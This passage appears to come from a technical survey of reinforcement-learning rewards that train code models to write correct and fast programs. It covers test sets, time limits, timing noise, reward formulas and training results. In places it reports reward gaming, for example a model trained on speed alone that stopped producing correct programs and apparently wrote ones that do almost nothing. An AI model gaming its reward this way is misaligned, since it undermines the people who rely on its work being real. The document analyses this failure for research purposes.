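A fixed limit of 2 seconds was too loose to matter. It raised p50 by 1.5 points over the same tests with no limit, within the margin of about 2 points for comparing two runs. Cutting the limit to half a second raised p50 by another 7.3 points and left correctness about the same. A pass/fail reward can therefore train a model to write fast programs if the inputs are large and the limit is well chosen. Here it came within 2 points of the 31.3 per cent reached by the best reward that ranked programs by measured running time.

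The time limit from the best 20 per cent of human solutions was too tight. It produced the highest share of fast programs among the correct ones, but correctness fell by almost 8 points compared with the added tests alone, so the model wrote fewer programs that were both correct and fast than with the half-second limit. Strictness doesn't explain every result, since the limit from the best 50 per cent did worse at p50 than both the looser and the tighter limits. The number of time-outs the reward allowed was also adjustable and may have affected the results.

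Setting each test's time limit at a percentile of the human times on that test worked badly. After 5,000 steps, models trained this way wrote correct programs 31.0 to 35.5 per cent of the time, while two comparison models reached 40.9 and 42.9 per cent. A good human solution can be slow on a few tests and miss the limits there. When the limits come from the best solutions overall, those solutions can meet them on every test. Chambon and colleagues stopped the runs early because in too many groups of programs, every program earned the same reward, which left the model nothing to learn from.

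Filtering out the slowest tests probably makes a short time limit fair, because good programs finish quickly on all the tests that remain. But the filter must still leave some demanding tests. Keeping only the tests that averaged under 0.1 seconds gave a p50 no better than using the added tests with no special limit. Similarly, raising the cap on input and output length from 1,000 to 10 million characters increased p50 from 20.0 to 28.6 per cent.

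A filter that suits one model can be too strict for another. Compared with the added tests alone, the 2-second filter lowered correctness on Qwen 2.5 32B from 60.0 to 48.2 per cent and raised p50 only from 28.7 to 31.2 per cent. The same filter left correctness unchanged on the 7B model and lowered it by one point on CWM 32B. Adding large tests also made training about 25 per cent longer.

### Inputs chosen to expose growth rates

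In *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team tested the choice of inputs with a reward that already measured efficiency. They gave correct programs extra reward for executing fewer processor instructions than other correct programs for the same problem. In some runs, but not others, they counted instructions on synthetic inputs chosen to clearly separate methods with different growth rates.

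With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as the starting model, the special inputs raised the efficiency score on the EvalPerf benchmark from 81.9 to 90.8. This score is the percentage of reference solutions that a program outruns. On Mercury, the efficiency score rose from 76.9 to 80.6. Correctness fell from 80.9 to 78.1 per cent on EvalPerf and from 90.7 to 88.8 per cent on Mercury. Feng and colleagues say that correctness falls most where tests cover too few cases.

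The size of the benefit is uncertain. The paper reports the same comparison for the instruction-tuned version of the model, but that version's listed scores without the special inputs are identical to the first model's in all four columns, which suggests a copying error. With the special inputs, the instruction-tuned model scored 84.0 on EvalPerf. This is a gain of 2 points if the listed score without them is correct; otherwise the gain is unknown.

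### Checking a test set before training

These results suggest a procedure for deciding whether a set of tests can support a reward for speed:

1. Find the largest input that the task allows, and include tests close to that size along with small ones and edge cases. If the task allows only small inputs, use it to train correctness alone.
2. Take expected outputs from several trusted solutions that agree, and remove tests that most trusted solutions fail.
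3. Run a correct program known to be slow and one known to be fast. If both take about as long as an empty program, the test says nothing about speed. For the duplicates task, 100 items are too few, while 10,000 separate 5 seconds from a millisecond.
4. Check that many of the tests separate the two programs, so that the result does not depend on one extreme input. The gap should also be much larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same program.
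5. Set the time limit between the fast and slow programs' times, and confirm that good human solutions meet it on every test.
6. Sample a group of programs per problem from the model that is to be trained. If all of them fail, the tests or the limit are too strict for that model. If all pass, including slow ones, the limit is too loose.
7. During a short trial run, count time-outs and wrong answers separately. If wrong answers rise as fast as time-outs fall, the model can't yet write the faster methods correctly, and it needs easier problems or more training on correctness first.

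## Choosing which costs to measure and measuring them reliably

Good tests reveal differences in cost, but the designer still has to decide which costs to record. Running time gets most of the attention. A program also uses memory and energy, people have to maintain its code, and the model uses tokens and tool calls to write it.

### Costs as objectives and as limits

Training can treat a cost as an objective, where every reduction raises the reward, or as a limit, where only exceeding a threshold affects the reward. An objective makes sense when small reductions are useful and the measurement can detect them. If the cost does no harm below some level, or the measurement is too rough to rank programs, a limit is more suitable. Running time is usually treated as an objective, with a limit to stop programs that would run for hours.

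Peak memory is the most memory a program holds at any moment. The operating system can report it for a whole process, and Python's tracemalloc module can record it for memory that Python allocates. Tracing slows the program, so time and memory need to be measured in separate runs. Faster programs often need more memory. Checking a list of a million items for duplicates with a half-full hash table, at 16 bytes per slot, takes about 32 megabytes that the slower pairwise check doesn't need. A limit usually works well for peak memory, because a machine with a gigabyte free runs a 50-megabyte program no better than a 100-megabyte one but can't run one that needs two gigabytes.

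Memory over time is the sum of the memory a program holds at each moment. It matters when many programs share a machine or when a cloud provider charges for memory by the second. If the list of a million items takes 8 megabytes, the pairwise program holds that memory for 14 hours, or about 400,000 megabyte-seconds. The hash-set program holds 40 megabytes for a tenth of a second, or 4 megabyte-seconds. Its total is about 100,000 times smaller despite its higher peak. A reward can use memory over time in place of running time, but using both would count time twice.

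Energy is average power multiplied by time. Many processors have counters that estimate it for the whole chip, so nothing else should be running during the measurement. Energy roughly follows running time for a program on one core, but may not for a parallel program. One core drawing 20 watts for 8 seconds uses 160 joules, while eight cores drawing a total of 90 watts for 2 seconds use 180 joules. The parallel program is four times as fast but uses 12.5 per cent more energy. Energy is a suitable objective when the operator pays for electricity and the hardware is fixed. Otherwise, running time is an easier substitute.

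Ease of maintenance is harder to measure because the extra work falls on whoever changes the code later. Researchers either score the code's structure or give someone a further task that builds on the code and measure how often they succeed. Making code faster can also make it harder to maintain. Chambon and colleagues noticed that models trained for speed tended to drop class wrappers and other interface structure. These slow a program slightly, but a test harness may rely on them. Chambon and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of instruction-following examples in the Qwen models' earlier training. Setting a limit, such as a required interface or a maximum complexity per function, is safer here than making maintainability an objective, because a model can improve a structural score by splitting functions without making the code clearer.

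The resources a model itself uses, such as money and time, are easy to count, but they don't convert into one another at a fixed rate. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) recorded the money and time that coding agents spent on each stage of a programming project. GPT 5.5 and GLM 5.1 both cost about $1.50 per stage, but GPT 5.5 took 6 minutes and GLM 5.1 took 31.

Whether extra tokens are worthwhile depends on how often the program will run. Suppose that finding a faster method takes 5,000 more tokens at $10 per million, and that the method saves a tenth of a second per run on a processor that costs 4 cents an hour. The tokens cost 5 cents, and the program must run about 45,000 times to save that much, so buying them for a script that runs once loses money.

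Rewarding a model for using fewer tokens could make its programs slower if fast methods need longer reasoning. Chambon and colleagues saw no particular difference in reasoning length between models trained for correctness and models trained for speed, which used about 9,000 tokens on easy problems and 16,000 on hard ones. That doesn't show what would happen if the reward also favoured short reasoning. Because token counts are exact while timings are noisy, a model rewarded for both short reasoning and fast programs would probably learn to save tokens first. A cap on tokens or tool calls avoids this as long as it is high enough for the hard problems.

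### When a cost counts for little or nothing

Orlanski and colleagues studied maintenance with 36 projects, each split into three to eight stages. At every stage the agent received new requirements and had to extend its own earlier code, without seeing the tests. The researchers measured structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions:

mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

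erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, so each additional branch raises it. A function with complexity 12 and 100 lines has a mass of 120. If the rest of the program is two functions, each with complexity 3, 25 lines and a mass of 15, erosion is 120/150, or 0.8.

Erosion rose over time in 77 per cent of the agents' projects, compared with 53 per cent of 473 human-written Python repositories. In one project by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 as the agent added near-identical branches for each new option. The share of duplicated or needlessly wordy code also rose in 75.5 per cent of projects.

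Most of this code did not pass every test. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed the full set at only 14.8 per cent of stages, although it passed the tests of core functions at 66.8 per cent. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* gives more direct evidence from 963 successive code changes in six Python repositories. Even when agents passed the functional tests, they added more complexity and technical debt than human developers did. *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?* measures the effect on later work. Success rates on the same follow-up task were 1 to 13 percentage points lower on code written by agents than on code written by humans.

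All three studies show that tests of behaviour can miss the decay, but they tested finished agents, so they don't show that a pass/fail reward caused it. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT 5.5 to avoid wordy and over-engineered code, average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the cost per stage rose from $1.51 to $1.68 and the share of stages that passed every test fell from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent. The drop in correctness may be exaggerated, because the figures for the plain prompt come from each model's best run.

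The evidence on memory comes from Curti's master's thesis at the Polytechnic University of Milan, *An LLM-based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Code Optimization*. Curti trained models to rewrite slow Python programs, first on pairs of slow and fast programs and then with reinforcement learning. A rewrite that passed the tests earned a reward of 1, plus 0.25 times a speed ratio and 0.05 times a memory ratio. The table shows results on 100 test programs.

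| Model and stage | Correct | Memory ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, original | 44% | 0.89 |
| After training on pairs | 37% | 1.04 |
| After reinforcement learning | 72% | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, original | 40% | 0.63 |
| After training on pairs | 53% | 0.86 |
| After reinforcement learning | 35% | 0.28 |

Curti says that a ratio above 1 means the rewrite uses less memory than the original program. By that definition, reinforcement learning made memory use much worse. The printed formula gives the ratio the opposite meaning, because it divides new memory by old. But the reward contains the same ratio, so if the code used one definition throughout, training lowered the ratio even though the reward was meant to raise it.

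The weights suggest why. A fall in the memory ratio from 1.04 to 0.64 lowers the reward by 0.02, whereas passing the tests adds at least 1. A 10 per cent timing error changes the speed term by 0.025, more than the whole loss on memory. Memory therefore had almost no effect on the reward. The result is still weak evidence, because the test set is small and different programs succeeded at each stage.

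### Clock time, instruction counts and simulated machines

Wall-clock time is the time between a program's start and end. It is what users experience, and it includes waiting for the disk or for other programs to free the processor. CPU time excludes this waiting but still varies, for instance when other programs compete for the processor's cache, a small, fast memory next to the cores.

Feng and colleagues counted processor instructions to avoid the randomness of operating-system scheduling. The count hardly changes when the same program runs again on the same input. Counts can differ enormously between programs, so Feng and colleagues took the logarithm. Doubling the number of instructions then adds the same amount whether the program started at one million or one billion.

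An instruction count doesn't capture how much instructions differ in the time they take. Reading a number from the cache takes about a nanosecond, while reading it from main memory can take a hundred. A program that jumps around in a large array can therefore be many times slower than one that reads it in order, even if both execute the same number of instructions. The count also doesn't reflect the time saved by spreading work over several cores.

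A simulator models a computer's processor, caches and memory and calculates how long a program would take to run there. PIE, the collection of slow and fast program pairs, used a simulator called gem5. Simulated times repeat exactly and include the effect of the caches, but they hold only for the simulated machine, and simulation is slow. In one of Chambon and colleagues' smaller training runs, the model learned from between 320,000 and 480,000 programs, with about 119 speed tests for each problem. That makes up to 57 million test runs, which would take about seven months of processor time at the average speed of the human solutions. A simulator a thousand times slower would need about 600 years. Simulation is therefore more practical for checking a few hundred finished programs than for computing rewards.

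### How much timings vary

Chambon and colleagues report that the PIE study found that timings of identical code on ordinary hardware could differ by a factor of 1.91. A reward based on such timings would reinforce programs for random variation in their measured speed.

Chambon and colleagues first timed programs on the same machines that ran the training. They reran unchanged programs 425 times across 23 problems and ranked them each time against human solutions, whose times stayed fixed. A program's rank differed by 41 percentage points on average between its best and worst rerun, enough to move it from the fastest third to the slowest third. The programs were competing with the model and the rest of the training software for processors and memory.

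This noise can make problems look suitable for a speed reward when they aren't. The spread rule for selecting problems accepted 81.1 per cent of them when they were timed on the training machines, but only 48.2 per cent when they were timed on isolated ones. To correct the timings afterwards, the researchers fitted four kinds of curve to 36,660 pairs of local and isolated times, but all four predicted the isolated times worse than a plain average would have.

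They switched to a separate service that gives each program its own processor core and memory. On this service, repeated timings of the same program on the same test had a standard deviation of about 12 milliseconds. The standard deviation of a program's rank was 2.1 percentage points, down from 11.0 on the training machines.

Isolation does not prevent slow drift. The human solutions had been timed once, when the researchers built the dataset, and the service's speed changed afterwards as its load and software changed. A new program would then compete against old times. To correct this, the researchers reran human solutions to 33 problems about 20 times and fitted a straight line from the stored times to the fresh ones:

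fresh time = a + b × stored time

The fitted value of a was 53 milliseconds. Suppose b is 1 and the stored times of three human solutions are 100, 130 and 160 milliseconds. A new program that takes 140 milliseconds today appears to rank third of four. After correction, the human times are 153, 183 and 213 milliseconds, and the new program ranks first. The correction raised the rank correlation between stored and fresh measurements from 0.54 to 0.96, where 1 means identical order.

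Tests sometimes return no result. If each test does so with probability f, a program with n tests has at least one missing result with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 0.1 per cent and n = 150, 14 per cent of programs are affected. If a result was still missing after retries, Chambon and colleagues reran the test on the training machines but used the result only to judge correctness. If a speed test succeeded there, they recorded its time as the 10-second limit, because a time from a different machine could have made a slow program look fast.

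### Twenty milliseconds on a short and a long test

Chambon and colleagues describe timing noise with two terms:

measured time = true time × (1 + proportional noise) + fixed noise

Fixed noise comes from delays, such as starting a process, that do not depend on how long the program runs, so it distorts short tests the most. Suppose program A needs five-sixths of program B's time on every test, and a delay adds 20 milliseconds to A's measured time. On a test that takes B 60 milliseconds, A measures 70 milliseconds and wrongly appears slower. The same delay barely matters when B takes 6 seconds, because A still measures only 5.02 seconds.

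| | A, short test | B, short test | A, long test | B, long test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True time | 50 ms | 60 ms | 1,000 ms | 1,200 ms |
| Measured time | 70 ms | 60 ms | 1,020 ms | 1,200 ms |

On the short test B now appears faster. On the long test A is still clearly ahead, although the delay is the same.

In practice both timings vary. If each has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, however long the program runs, their difference has a standard deviation of about 28. The short test then ranks the programs wrongly 36 per cent of the time. Averaging about 44 timings of each program brings that below 1 per cent. A single run of the long test does better, even with added noise of 5 per cent of the running time. Repetition helps only against noise that varies from run to run. If the machine was slower all morning, averaging the morning's timings doesn't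 remove the error.

Comparing two programs on many tests and seeing which is faster on more of them is more reliable than checking both against a time limit, because a single slow run can put a program over the limit. In simulations with short tests and fixed noise of around 100 milliseconds, Chambon and colleagues found that using a time limit identified the faster of two programs only about 55 per cent of the time.

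### What to compare a time with

Even an exact time means little alone, because two seconds may be excellent for one problem and terrible for another. Rewards based on raw seconds also give too much weight in training to problems with long running times. Suppose two programs take 4 and 2 seconds on one problem, and two others take 0.10 and 0.05 seconds on a lighter one. The faster program is twice as fast in both cases, but the first difference in seconds is 40 times as large. Dividing reward differences by the group's standard deviation removes this imbalance, but when all the programs in a group are equally fast, it magnifies noise to the same size as a real difference.

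A yardstick converts a program's runtime in seconds into a score that can be compared across problems. The choice of yardstick affects how good a program looks, as the table shows for a program that takes 2 seconds.

| Yardstick | Times to compare with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline program | 10 s | 5 times as fast |
| Expert solution | 0.5 s | a quarter of the expert's speed |
| 100 human solutions | 70 take less than 2 s | in the slowest 30% |
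| The model's other correct programs | 2.5, 3 and 6 s | fastest of four |

When the task is to speed up existing code, that code serves as the baseline, and the speedup ratio is easy to understand. But the ratio depends heavily on how inefficient the baseline is, since a fivefold gain is easy if the original was carelessly written.

An expert solution shows how much improvement is known to be possible. Feng and colleagues point out that writing one for every problem is expensive and that even careful hand-tuning can't guarantee the best possible program. A model can keep improving after it beats the expert, and a score capped at the expert's speed would hide those gains.

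Comparing a program with many human solutions makes the measure depend less on any one programmer. Chambon and colleagues stored 176,249 correct solutions for their 1,302 problems, about 135 per problem. They tried 17 ways of turning the timings into a rank and chose one based on the average rank across tests. This rank varied by about 3 points between repeated measurements, while strong and weak solutions were 47 points apart. But ranks ignore the size of a gap, so running a millisecond faster than another solution counts as much as running ten seconds faster. Collections of human solutions also exist mainly for contest problems, and their stored times need correcting for drift.

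In Chambon and colleagues' experiments with Qwen 2.5 7B, rewards based on raw seconds scored at most 11.1 per cent on p30, compared with 19.1 per cent for the best reward based on human ranks. Both used the large speed tests. The ranking reward also had a cut-off at the fastest 30 per cent, so the choice between seconds and ranks may not explain the whole gap.

Comparing a program with the model's other correct programs, as Feng and colleagues did, needs no outside solutions. If the programs are timed close together, drift in the measurements affects them all alike. The comparison also becomes stricter as the model improves. But the same program can score well in a slow group and badly in a fast one, and if every program uses brute force, the comparison rewards only minor differences between them. This method is useful in training but can't show whether one model writes faster code than another.

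### A checklist for usable measurements

1. Decide for each cost whether it is an objective, a limit or neither. Record the costs that don't affect the reward as well, so that any decline is visible.
2. Time programs on machines that do no other work, with a fixed number of cores and a fixed amount of memory.
3. Rerun a sample of programs about 20 times and check that their final scores, not only their times, stay nearly the same.
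4. Choose a yardstick that exists for every training problem, and run competing programs close together in time.
5. Retime some reference solutions at regular intervals and correct stored times when the machines' speed has changed.
6. Fix a rule for missing measurements before training starts, and never fill a gap with a time from another kind of machine.
7. Count instructions for a sample of programs. If a program's time changes between runs but its instruction count doesn't, the cause is probably the machine.

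## Combining correctness and speed in one reward and training on it

Training needs a single number for each program, so the designer has to combine the test result and the speed measurement into one reward. Even with good tests and accurate timings, training can fail if the reward gives credit to fast programs that don't work, or gives speed too little credit to matter.

### Three programs under four rewards

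Let c be 1 if a program passes every correctness test and 0 otherwise, and let v be a speed score from 0 (very slow) to 1 (very fast). A wrong program can have a high speed score. For example, a duplicate check that returns "no duplicates" without reading the list is faster than any correct one. The table compares this program with two correct ones, the slow pairwise program and the fast hash-set program.

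| Reward | Formula | Wrong but fast | Correct but slow | Correct and fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only | v | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Even weighted sum | 0.5c + 0.5v | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Correctness gate with graded speed | c × (0.5 + 0.5v) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Single bar | 1 if c = 1 and v is high enough, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A reward for speed alone ranks the useless program above the pairwise one, and an evenly weighted sum of correctness and speed ties them. Raising the weight on correctness to 0.7 breaks the tie, since the useless program then earns 0.3 and the pairwise program 0.7. But on a hard problem every program in a group may be wrong, and any weighted sum then reinforces the fastest wrong program, which may be one that exits immediately. With a correctness gate or a single bar, all the wrong programs earn 0 and the group has no effect on training.

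The single bar also gives the useless program and the pairwise one the same reward, but that reward is zero. However, a model then gets no credit for its first correct program if that program is slow. The gate gives credit for that program, but the designer has to decide how much of the reward should depend on speed.

### Reward formulas in use

Yang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *ACECode*, used an early correctness gate. A program that passed all tests earned

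0.5 + 0.5 × min((reference time / program time)^k, 1)

where k controls how quickly the reward falls as the program gets slower. With k = 1, a program that takes twice as long as the human reference solution earns 0.75. A program that failed a test received −0.3, and one that didn't compile received −0.5.

Yang and colleagues trained four models of about 7 billion parameters with proximal policy optimisation, the older method that GRPO simplified. The share of test tasks solved rose by 0.8 to 7.1 percentage points. On tasks that a model solved both before and after training, the typical running time fell by only 0.5 to 10.9 per cent. The reward formula may partly explain the small gains in speed, because passing all the tests instead of failing one raised the reward by at least 0.8, while speed could add at most 0.5.

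Jing and colleagues' RLPF reward measures how much of the difference in running time between a task's baseline program and its expert solution a new program makes up:

gap closed = (baseline time − program time) / (baseline time − expert time)

Values below 0 count as 0, and values above 1 count as 1. A correct program then earns

R = max(0.15, gap closed + 0.16 × F + 0.10 × E)

where F is 1 if the program is faster than the baseline and E is 1 if it is at least as fast as the expert's. Wrong programs earn more the further they get: −0.05 if the answer contains no usable code, 0 if the code doesn't compile, 0.05 if it crashes and 0.10 if it runs but gives wrong output.

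Suppose the baseline takes 10 seconds and the expert's program takes 2 seconds. A correct program that takes 4 seconds saves 6 of the possible 8 seconds, or 0.75 of the gap, so its reward is 0.75 + 0.16 = 0.91.

| Program | Gap closed | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output, any speed | – | 0.10 |
| Correct, 12 seconds | 0 | 0.15 |
| Correct, 9 seconds | 0.125 | 0.285 |
| Correct, 4 seconds | 0.75 | 0.91 |
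| Correct, 2 seconds | 1 | 1.26 |
| Correct, 1 second | 1 | 1.26 |

Every correct program gets a higher reward than every wrong one. The reward for speed depends on the number of seconds saved, so the first improvements raise it most. Cutting the runtime from 10 to 5 seconds closes 0.625 of the gap, while cutting it from 5 to 2.5 closes only another 0.31. A program faster than the expert's gets no extra reward.

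Feng and colleagues' reward compares a correct program with the model's other correct programs for the same problem. Let N be the program's instruction count, and let N_slow and N_fast be the highest and lowest counts among the correct programs. With L = log(N_slow/N_fast), the reward is

R = 1 + min(1, L) × log(N_slow/N) / L

The slowest correct program always receives a reward of 1, and the fastest can receive up to 2. With natural logarithms, correct programs that execute 8, 4 and 1 million instructions receive 1, 1.33 and 2. If the slowest executes 10 per cent more instructions than the fastest, the slowest receives 1 and the fastest about 1.10, so a small difference in speed produces a small difference in reward. A program that fails a test receives 0, one without the required function receives −0.5, and an answer in the wrong format receives −1.5.

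Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AMDKernelVault*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. A kernel earned 0.4 for compiling and another 1.0 for correct output. If it was also faster than the reference by a factor s, it earned an extra

min(0.375 × (log₂ s)², 1.5)

A kernel 1.1 times as fast as the reference gains 0.007, one twice as fast gains 0.375, and one four times as fast reaches the cap of 1.5. The squared logarithm gives almost no reward for tiny speed-ups, which may be timing noise. The cap keeps a single outlier measurement from dominating an update.

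On the benchmark TritonBench-G, reinforcement learning raised the share of kernels that this model got right within three attempts from 10.3 to 33.2 per cent. The average speed-up of its correct kernels rose from 1.19 to 1.46. Liu and colleagues did not train a version without the speed term, and the two averages cover different kernels, so the results don't show how much of the increase in speed-up came from that term.

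### One model trained with different rewards

Chambon and colleagues compared the main forms of reward by training Qwen 2.5 7B with each one for 10,000 steps on the same problems. All the runs in the table used the large-input tests they had added. In every row except the first two, the speed score was a program's average rank against human solutions. The single bar required an average rank in the fastest 30 per cent.

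| Reward | Correct (p100) | Correct and in the fastest half (p50) | In the fastest 30% (p30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Correct programs earn more for a shorter running time | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% |
| Speed only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and speed as separate training tasks | 30.3% | 21.8% | 13.6% |
| Weighted sum | 35.8% | 25.4% | 15.1% |
| Correctness gate, continuous speed credit | 47.6% | 24.3% | 12.7% |
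| Correctness gate, speed credit in several steps | 47.1% | 27.5% | 15.5% |
| Correctness gate, one step for speed | 47.6% | 29.8% | 17.8% |
| Single bar | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |

Compared with correctness-only training, rewarding a shorter running time improved the result at p50 by about a point but lowered correctness by nearly four points. When speed was the only objective, the model stopped writing correct programs altogether. It had probably learned to write programs that finish quickly because they do almost nothing.

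The model lost much of its correctness when trained on a weighted sum of correctness and speed. Chambon and colleagues trained four versions, using either human ranks or time-outs to measure speed, and correctness ended between 35.8 and 42.2 per cent. They blame the partial reward that fast but wrong programs receive. Treating correctness and speed as separate tasks did no better overall, probably for the same reason, since half of the training then rewards speed whether or not a program works.

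The single bar has the highest p50 and p30 scores and keeps correctness almost level. Its lead over the gate with one step is 1.5 points at p50, which is within the margin of about 2 points for comparing two runs. Both score clearly higher than the gate with continuous credit, so the important difference is between coarse and graded credit for speed. *Making Execution Time a Trainable Reward for Code Generation* also compares graded and binary rewards on this model. Its best binary reward raised the speed-conditioned score from 18.1 to 27.7 per cent and kept most of the correctness.

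The strictness of the speed requirement also matters. Requiring an average rank in the fastest 80 per cent gave a p50 of only 22.9 per cent, because most correct programs already met that standard. Requiring a rank in the fastest 50 or 30 per cent gave 30.5 and 31.3 per cent respectively, too small a difference to show which threshold is better.

Training with the single bar also let the model write fast programs for more problems. It met the p50 standard at least once in ten attempts on 56.1 per cent of problems, compared with 47.2 per cent after correctness-only training on the same tests. If training had only made the model produce its existing fast programs more often, this figure would probably have changed less.

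### Larger models and the price in correctness

The results on two 32-billion-parameter models are less uniform. All the runs in this table used the added tests.

| Model and reward | p100 | p50 | p30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWM 32B, correctness only | 71.5% | 35.6% | 17.1% |
| CWM 32B, single bar | 70.2% | 50.4% | 30.9% |
| CWM 32B, gate with several steps | 70.1% | 46.6% | 28.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, correctness only | 60.0% | 28.7% | 14.2% |
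| Qwen 2.5 32B, single bar | 55.7% | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, gate with several steps | 59.6% | 36.3% | 21.8% |

Chambon and colleagues describe correctness as stable, which is true relative to correctness-only training on the original tests, where Qwen 2.5 32B scored 54.8 per cent. But better tests alone had raised that model's score to 60.0 per cent, and with the single bar it scored 4.3 points lower than that. The gate with several steps kept nearly all of the gain from better tests and still reached 36.3 per cent at p50. Which reward is better for this model depends on how much the user values a correct but slow program.

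The form of the reward mattered less for CWM 32B. Even with a weighted sum, the model reached 68.3 per cent correctness and 49.9 per cent at p50. A model that already solves most problems produces few groups in which every program is wrong, so a weighted sum less often reinforces a wrong program for its speed.

Adding up separate scores can also improve typical speed while producing more very slow programs. Du, Luu and colleagues (2025), in *Afterburner*, trained models to improve code in repeated rounds. In each round, the model receives the problem, the current program and its measured performance, and writes a new version. The best version so far goes into the next round. According to Chambon and colleagues, the training reward added up scores for format, correctness and efficiency. Training with this reward made the code more efficient overall, but the share of solutions slower than every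 human solution rose from 0.33 to 7.33 per cent.

This rise may include problems that the model used to fail and now solves by brute force, so it doesn't prove that training slowed down programs that had been fast. Either way, an average gain in speed can hide a growing number of very slow programs.

### Why graded credit failed in one study and worked in another

A graded speed reward worked well for Jing and colleagues but poorly for Chambon and colleagues. Several differences between the studies could explain why.

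Chambon and colleagues suggest that coarse steps filter out timing noise before it reaches the model, but this is probably only part of the explanation. On their isolated machines, the remaining noise in a program's rank was small compared with the usual difference between a strong and a weak solution. A step also makes noise worse for programs close to it, since a tiny change in measured time can decide their whole reward.

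The size of the incentive seems more important. With continuous credit, a wrong program earned −1 and a correct one between 0 and 1, depending on its rank. Moving a correct program from the middle of the human ranking to the fastest 30 per cent added only 0.2 to its reward, while turning a wrong program into a correct one added at least 1. With the single bar, the same gain in rank lifts a program from the lowest reward to the highest. Chambon and colleagues also tried continuous rewards in which speed mattered even less:

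| Part of the reward range that depends on speed | p100 | p50 | p30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 47.6% | 24.3% | 12.7% |
| One third | 47.1% | 21.9% | 10.7% |
| One quarter | 46.4% | 21.4% | 10.4% |

As the speed range shrank, the p50 score fell towards the 20.6 per cent of correctness-only training, and correctness did not improve in return.

In RLPF, rewards run from −0.05 to 1.26, and 85 per cent of that range, from 0.15 upwards, depends on how fast a correct program runs. A program that passes the tests but is not fast receives little more than one that gives wrong output.

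On Jing and colleagues' tasks, the graded score was also close to a step function. Of the trained model's correct programs, 68 per cent closed at least four-fifths of the gap to the expert, 15 per cent were no faster than the baseline, and only 17 per cent fell in between. On many of these tasks, a single change, such as a better low-level operation, brings most of the possible gain. Among the programs that beat the baseline, the median speed-up was 4.77, so timing noise rarely hid an improvement, even though Jing and colleagues timed each program only once during training.

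The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, because neither tested the other's reward and their tasks differ. Only Jing and colleagues' model starts from an existing program. Testing a single-threshold reward and the RLPF formula on the same tasks would show whether graded credit has any advantage of its own.

### What the parts of the RLPF reward contribute

Jing and colleagues also trained versions of the model with one part of the reward removed. In the last column of the table, a failed program counts as closing none of the gap.

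| Reward | Tasks solved | Faster than the baseline | Average gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RLPF | 54.6% | 46.4% | 38.6% |
| No bonus for beating the baseline | 40.5% | 32.0% | 25.4% |
| No bonus for matching the expert | 39.9% | 31.0% | 25.1% |
| No credit for progress by failed programs | 39.5% | 31.0% | 24.2% |
| Running time only | 37.9% | 31.7% | 24.7% |
| Correctness only | 50.0% | 31.7% | 29.0% |

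With the bonus for beating the baseline, any measurable improvement raises the reward. Judging by the formula, this seems to be the bonus's purpose, because without it a correct program would have to close more than 15 per cent of the gap to earn more than the minimum of 0.15.

But the results are hard to explain this way. Removing any one part lowered the share of tasks solved by about 15 points, to well below the correctness-only version, which has none of these parts. A bonus of 0.10 for matching the expert is unlikely to determine whether a model can solve 15 per cent of the tasks. Each version was run only once, so chance may account for much of the drop. Jing and colleagues write that the figures favour the full reward but can't show that each part is necessary.

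Unlike Chambon and colleagues' speed-only model, the version rewarded only for running time did not collapse. Jing and colleagues describe running time as useful only once a program is correct, so wrong programs probably earned nothing for speed. The effect of a "speed only" reward can therefore depend heavily on how wrong programs are scored.

Jing and colleagues also replaced the expert's solutions with correct programs written by GPT-5.4. The resulting model solved 50.3 per cent of tasks and closed 36.5 per cent of the gap on average, close to the full version's results. A strong model can therefore supply the target when there is no expert solution, but only for tasks that the strong model solves.

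### Groups in which every program earns the same

A stricter reward makes success rarer, and GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every program earns the same. If each program succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of such a group among G programs is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

Suppose 45 per cent of a model's programs for a problem are correct, and a third of those are fast enough to meet the speed threshold. With groups of eight, the chance of a wasted group is about 1 per cent if the reward requires only correctness and 27 per cent if it requires both correctness and speed. Increasing the group size to 16 reduces the 27 per cent to 7 per cent. Liu and colleagues started from a success rate of about 6 per cent. At that rate, 61 per cent of groups of eight would be wasted.

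Liu and colleagues' credit for compiling and RLPF's levels for failed programs reduce this waste by giving different rewards to programs that all fail. Chambon and colleagues instead sampled more programs per problem, 16 in their main runs. At the start of training with a single bar, around 40 to 50 per cent of groups could still be useless. Over a whole run of Qwen 2.5 7B, 25 per cent of batches were skipped in correctness-only training on the original tests, 28 per cent with the added tests and 32 per cent with the single bar.

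For CWM 32B, by contrast, the single bar reduced skipped batches by about a tenth. That model often solves an easy problem in all 16 attempts, and a speed requirement makes such groups informative.

### Keeping timing noise out of the updates

Chambon and colleagues also increased the batch size, the number of programs in each update, so that errors in individual timings would tend to cancel out. Depending on the reward, this raised correctness by 10 to 25 per cent of its previous value, p50 by up to 35 per cent and p30 by up to 60 per cent. These gains are as large as those from many changes to the reward, so two rewards can be compared fairly only if both runs use the same batch size.

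Their advantage formula also limits the effect of noise because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Suppose that one program in a group of 16 earns the reward only because of a lucky timing measurement. Dividing by the standard deviation would give it an advantage of 3.9, compared with 1.0 for each successful program in a group where half succeed. Without the division, the advantages are 0.94 and 0.5, so the lucky program has less influence relative to those in the other group. Liu and colleagues also dropped the division, after training with it had collapsed.

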